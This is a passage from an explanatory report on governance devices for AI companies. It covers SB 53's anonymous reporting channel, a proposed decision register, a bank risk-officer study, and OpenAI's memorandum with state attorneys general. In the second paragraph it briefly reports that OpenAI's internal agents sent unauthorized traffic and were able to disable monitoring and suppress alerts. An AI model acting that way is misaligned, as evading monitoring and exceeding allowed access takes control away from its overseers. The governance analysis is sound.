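California's SB 53 requires large developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports from the staff who assess or manage the most serious risks. The company must give anyone who makes a report monthly updates on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. Leaders cannot lawfully close this channel, but they can ignore the reports. They can also punish a suspected critic in ways that are hard to prove, such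 as assigning dull work or withholding promotions. After the Hugging Face break-in, attorneys general from 15 states called on OpenAI to protect employees from retaliation for reporting harmful conduct, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026).

Protection does not help if staff fail to recognize what they have seen. OpenAI engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorized traffic in May 2026, but the company did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. A duty to report anything unexplained might have brought the evidence sooner to someone who understood it. Sometimes staff may see nothing. In October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to the Associated Press.

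### A written record of who overrode whom

Leaders can ignore a warning cheaply if nobody later finds out that anyone gave it. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose two documents to change this. A governance map lists who can stop a training run, a release or a running agent, who can override that person, and which body the company must tell about an override. A decision register has an entry for each important decision, which staff begin before the decision takes effect. It records:

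- who supplied the evidence
- who challenged the decision, and what they said
- who decided
- whether the company could still stop or reverse the decision
- what happened afterwards

The public would see a summary with the decision-maker's name. Only an independent supervisor would see the evidence and the names of those who objected, so that a junior employee could object safely. If a leader overrode a warning, the entry would name that leader.

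Companies might fill such documents with reassuring prose, so Rosenbacke and colleagues say an answer about control must contain a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that somebody has used or tested. A company that has never stopped anything should admit it. They also warn that a badly kept register achieves little. If staff log an objection after the decision, the entry shows that someone heard it but not that it could have changed the decision.

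In an invented example, an on-time launch has a 5 percent chance of causing serious harm, and an executive would lose $20 million in pay and reputation if it did and outsiders traced the decision to them. If a register raises the chance of being traced from 10 to 90 percent, the executive's expected loss rises from $100,000 to $900,000. That is enough to deter an override worth $500,000 to the executive, but not one worth $5 million. A register therefore has the most effect on close decisions, and the launches that matter most to a company are seldom close. The paper acknowledges that too much personal exposure also leads people to choose the decision that is easiest to defend.

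Rosenbacke and colleagues call publication a first step that one developer can take alone, though the developer would keep and summarize its own register until an independent supervisor exists. The next steps would be a contract giving an outsider the power to stop certain actions, and then a law. They do not think the contract could replace the law, because a developer facing a stop on years of work could withdraw from the contract or move the work elsewhere. They base their case on governance theory and fifty older mechanisms, from juries to flight recorders, but grant that neither establishes that the proposals would work in AI. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review.

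Management can stop keeping a register at any time, but past entries are harder to destroy. The 15 attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve all documents that might bear on the break-in, and a court can punish a company that destroys evidence after such a demand. But the prospect of a subpoena may persuade leaders to settle their riskiest decisions by telephone.

### What strong risk managers did for banks

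Nobody has measured how well these devices work in AI companies. Banks offer a partial comparison, because their traders and executives can earn bonuses from risks that turn into losses only years later. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger risk controls, lower risk*, studied 72 listed US bank holding companies, which held 78 percent of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. Using company filings, they built a yearly index of each bank's risk management from 1994 to 2009 out of six facts:

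- whether the bank had a chief risk officer for the whole company
- whether that officer was an executive
- whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had experience in banking or finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

They combined the six into one score using principal component analysis, which weights them to capture as much of the variation between banks as possible. Their main outcome was tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year. The typical loss was 4.7 percent a day.

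Banks that scored higher in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns during the crisis of 2007 and 2008. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year went with lower tail risk in the next. This held even when Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank only with itself in other years. But the simple correlation between the score and tail risk was weak, and the relationship became clear only after they adjusted for bank size and other differences.

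A cautious bank might hire a powerful risk officer and also avoid bad loans, even if the officer did not cause the caution. Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of lasting differences in culture, but a bank that became more cautious after a recent loss might strengthen its controls and cut its risks at the same time. Ellul and Yerramilli tried two more statistical methods, and the results suggested that such changes of attitude could not explain the whole result. They still consider it very difficult to separate the two explanations.

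Every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer by 2008, up from 40 percent in 1994, so the title alone did not prevent the crisis. The index mostly measures whether the officer had the rank and pay to be heard. Banks with high tail risk in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management than the others over the next decade. Companies that most need strong controls may therefore be the least inclined to build them, which is a serious problem for anyone relying on companies to do so voluntarily.

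Government supervisors oversaw all these banks, so the study suggests what internal structure adds to regulation but cannot show what it would achieve alone. Another limitation is that tail risk measures losses to shareholders. A risk officer who protects shareholders' money has allies that an AI safety team concerned about harm to people outside the company may lack.

### The attorneys general's hold on OpenAI

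A company's legal form can give outsiders power over it. OpenAI began as a charity, and California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state. In December 2024 his office questioned OpenAI about its plan to restructure, citing founding documents under which its assets were "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose", according to CalMatters' *California is investigating OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company* (2025). Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, carried out its own review, and neither state needed a new AI law to act.

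After about a year and a half of investigation and negotiation, Bonta announced that he had secured concessions, in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed on 27 October, sets out the terms on which he agreed not to object. The most important are these:

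- On safety and security, directors of OpenAI's business may consider only its mission, and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit and has an effective right to approve the business's actions on safety. It can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair sits only on the nonprofit's board but can attend the business's board meetings. Within a year, at least one more director must also serve only the nonprofit.
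- The nonprofit must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a change of mission or a cut in its power to appoint directors.
- Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.
- A San Francisco court settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

Delaware's conditions overlap with these. They include advance notice of significant changes in governance, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

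OpenAI cannot rewrite this agreement the way it can rewrite its safety framework. The agreement covers decisions about safety, and the regular meetings give officials some chance of noticing a breach. But it sets no penalty, and it gives the attorneys general notice of proposed changes rather than a veto, so one who disliked a change would probably have to go to court to stop it. The nonprofit's board also keeps the right to give up the special shares through which it controls the business. Kolter's access to the business's board meetings partly fixes the flaw that Caputo found, but Kolter still depends on what management tells that board.

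OpenAI has met at least one of the conditions on time. In September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety, as the second director to serve only the nonprofit. That was about six weeks before the deadline, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical assessment of the deal's first year. The foundation's other nine directors also sit on the business's board. When the deal was new, CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that OpenAI had not answered questions about how it would keep the foundation independent.

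The safety committee has used its power over releases, formally delaying them twice. But it had that power before the restructuring, so the delays are weak evidence for the agreement itself. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit had any staff to help the committee oversee the business, or that anything had yet triggered the 21-day notice. It also could not establish whether the committee had played any part in the decisions that led to the Hugging Face break-in. At the Musk trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and the business the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That is hard to reconcile with an agreement that puts the safety committee in the nonprofit.

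In May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups, asked Bonta to revisit the deal in light of evidence from the trial. Officials have since used other powers. Delaware served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena after the Hugging Face hack (Baker, 2026). California's November lawsuit relies on older laws that could also be used against a developer that had never been a charity. No court case to enforce the memorandum is publicly known.

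Bonta blamed the break-in on "an internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth and rapid model development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). If he is right, the duty to consider only the mission had little effect on the engineers' daily choices, perhaps because it applies to directors rather than to the people running the test.

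The agreement also depends on who holds office. *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG* (Baker, 2026) reports that in September a new political group linked to the AI industry paid for a burst of advertising in the Democratic primary for Delaware attorney general. An attorney general who owed a victory to such a group might let the agreement lapse. Other developers could not easily copy the arrangement. Anthropic, for example, has never been a charity, so California has no comparable authority over it.

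Both sides can cite the agreement as evidence. Because its force comes from charity law, it supports the view that only outside authority can bind developers. But charity law applied to OpenAI only because its founders had chosen an unusual structure ten years earlier.

### Which devices are hardest to remove

Leaders who wanted to remove these devices would face very different obstacles:

| Device | Who could remove it | What they would have to do |
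|---|---|---|
| Sign-off rule in a voluntary framework | The chief executive, unless the board objects | Revise the document |
| Decision register | Management | Stop keeping it, though past entries remain |
| Safety team with Caputo's protections | The board | Repeal its own rules |
| Safety committee's power to halt OpenAI's releases | The nonprofit's board | Give California advance notice, then defend the change if the state sues |
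| Anonymous reporting channel under SB 53 | California's legislature | Change the law |
| OpenAI's agreement with California | OpenAI and the attorney general together | Consent in writing |

The last three are the hardest to remove, and each is backed by a public authority. A developer that wants its own safeguards to last could therefore arrange to need an outside party's consent before changing them. A private contract could partly serve this purpose, provided that the other party did not also profit from a faster release.

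Leaders can also weaken a device without removing it, by leaving a committee of part-time directors without staff or appointing reviewers who rarely object. A safety team can dissolve even if no one is dismissed, because protection from removal does not keep people who choose to leave. Caputo reports that almost half of OpenAI's AI safety researchers left in the year after the company replaced its original board.
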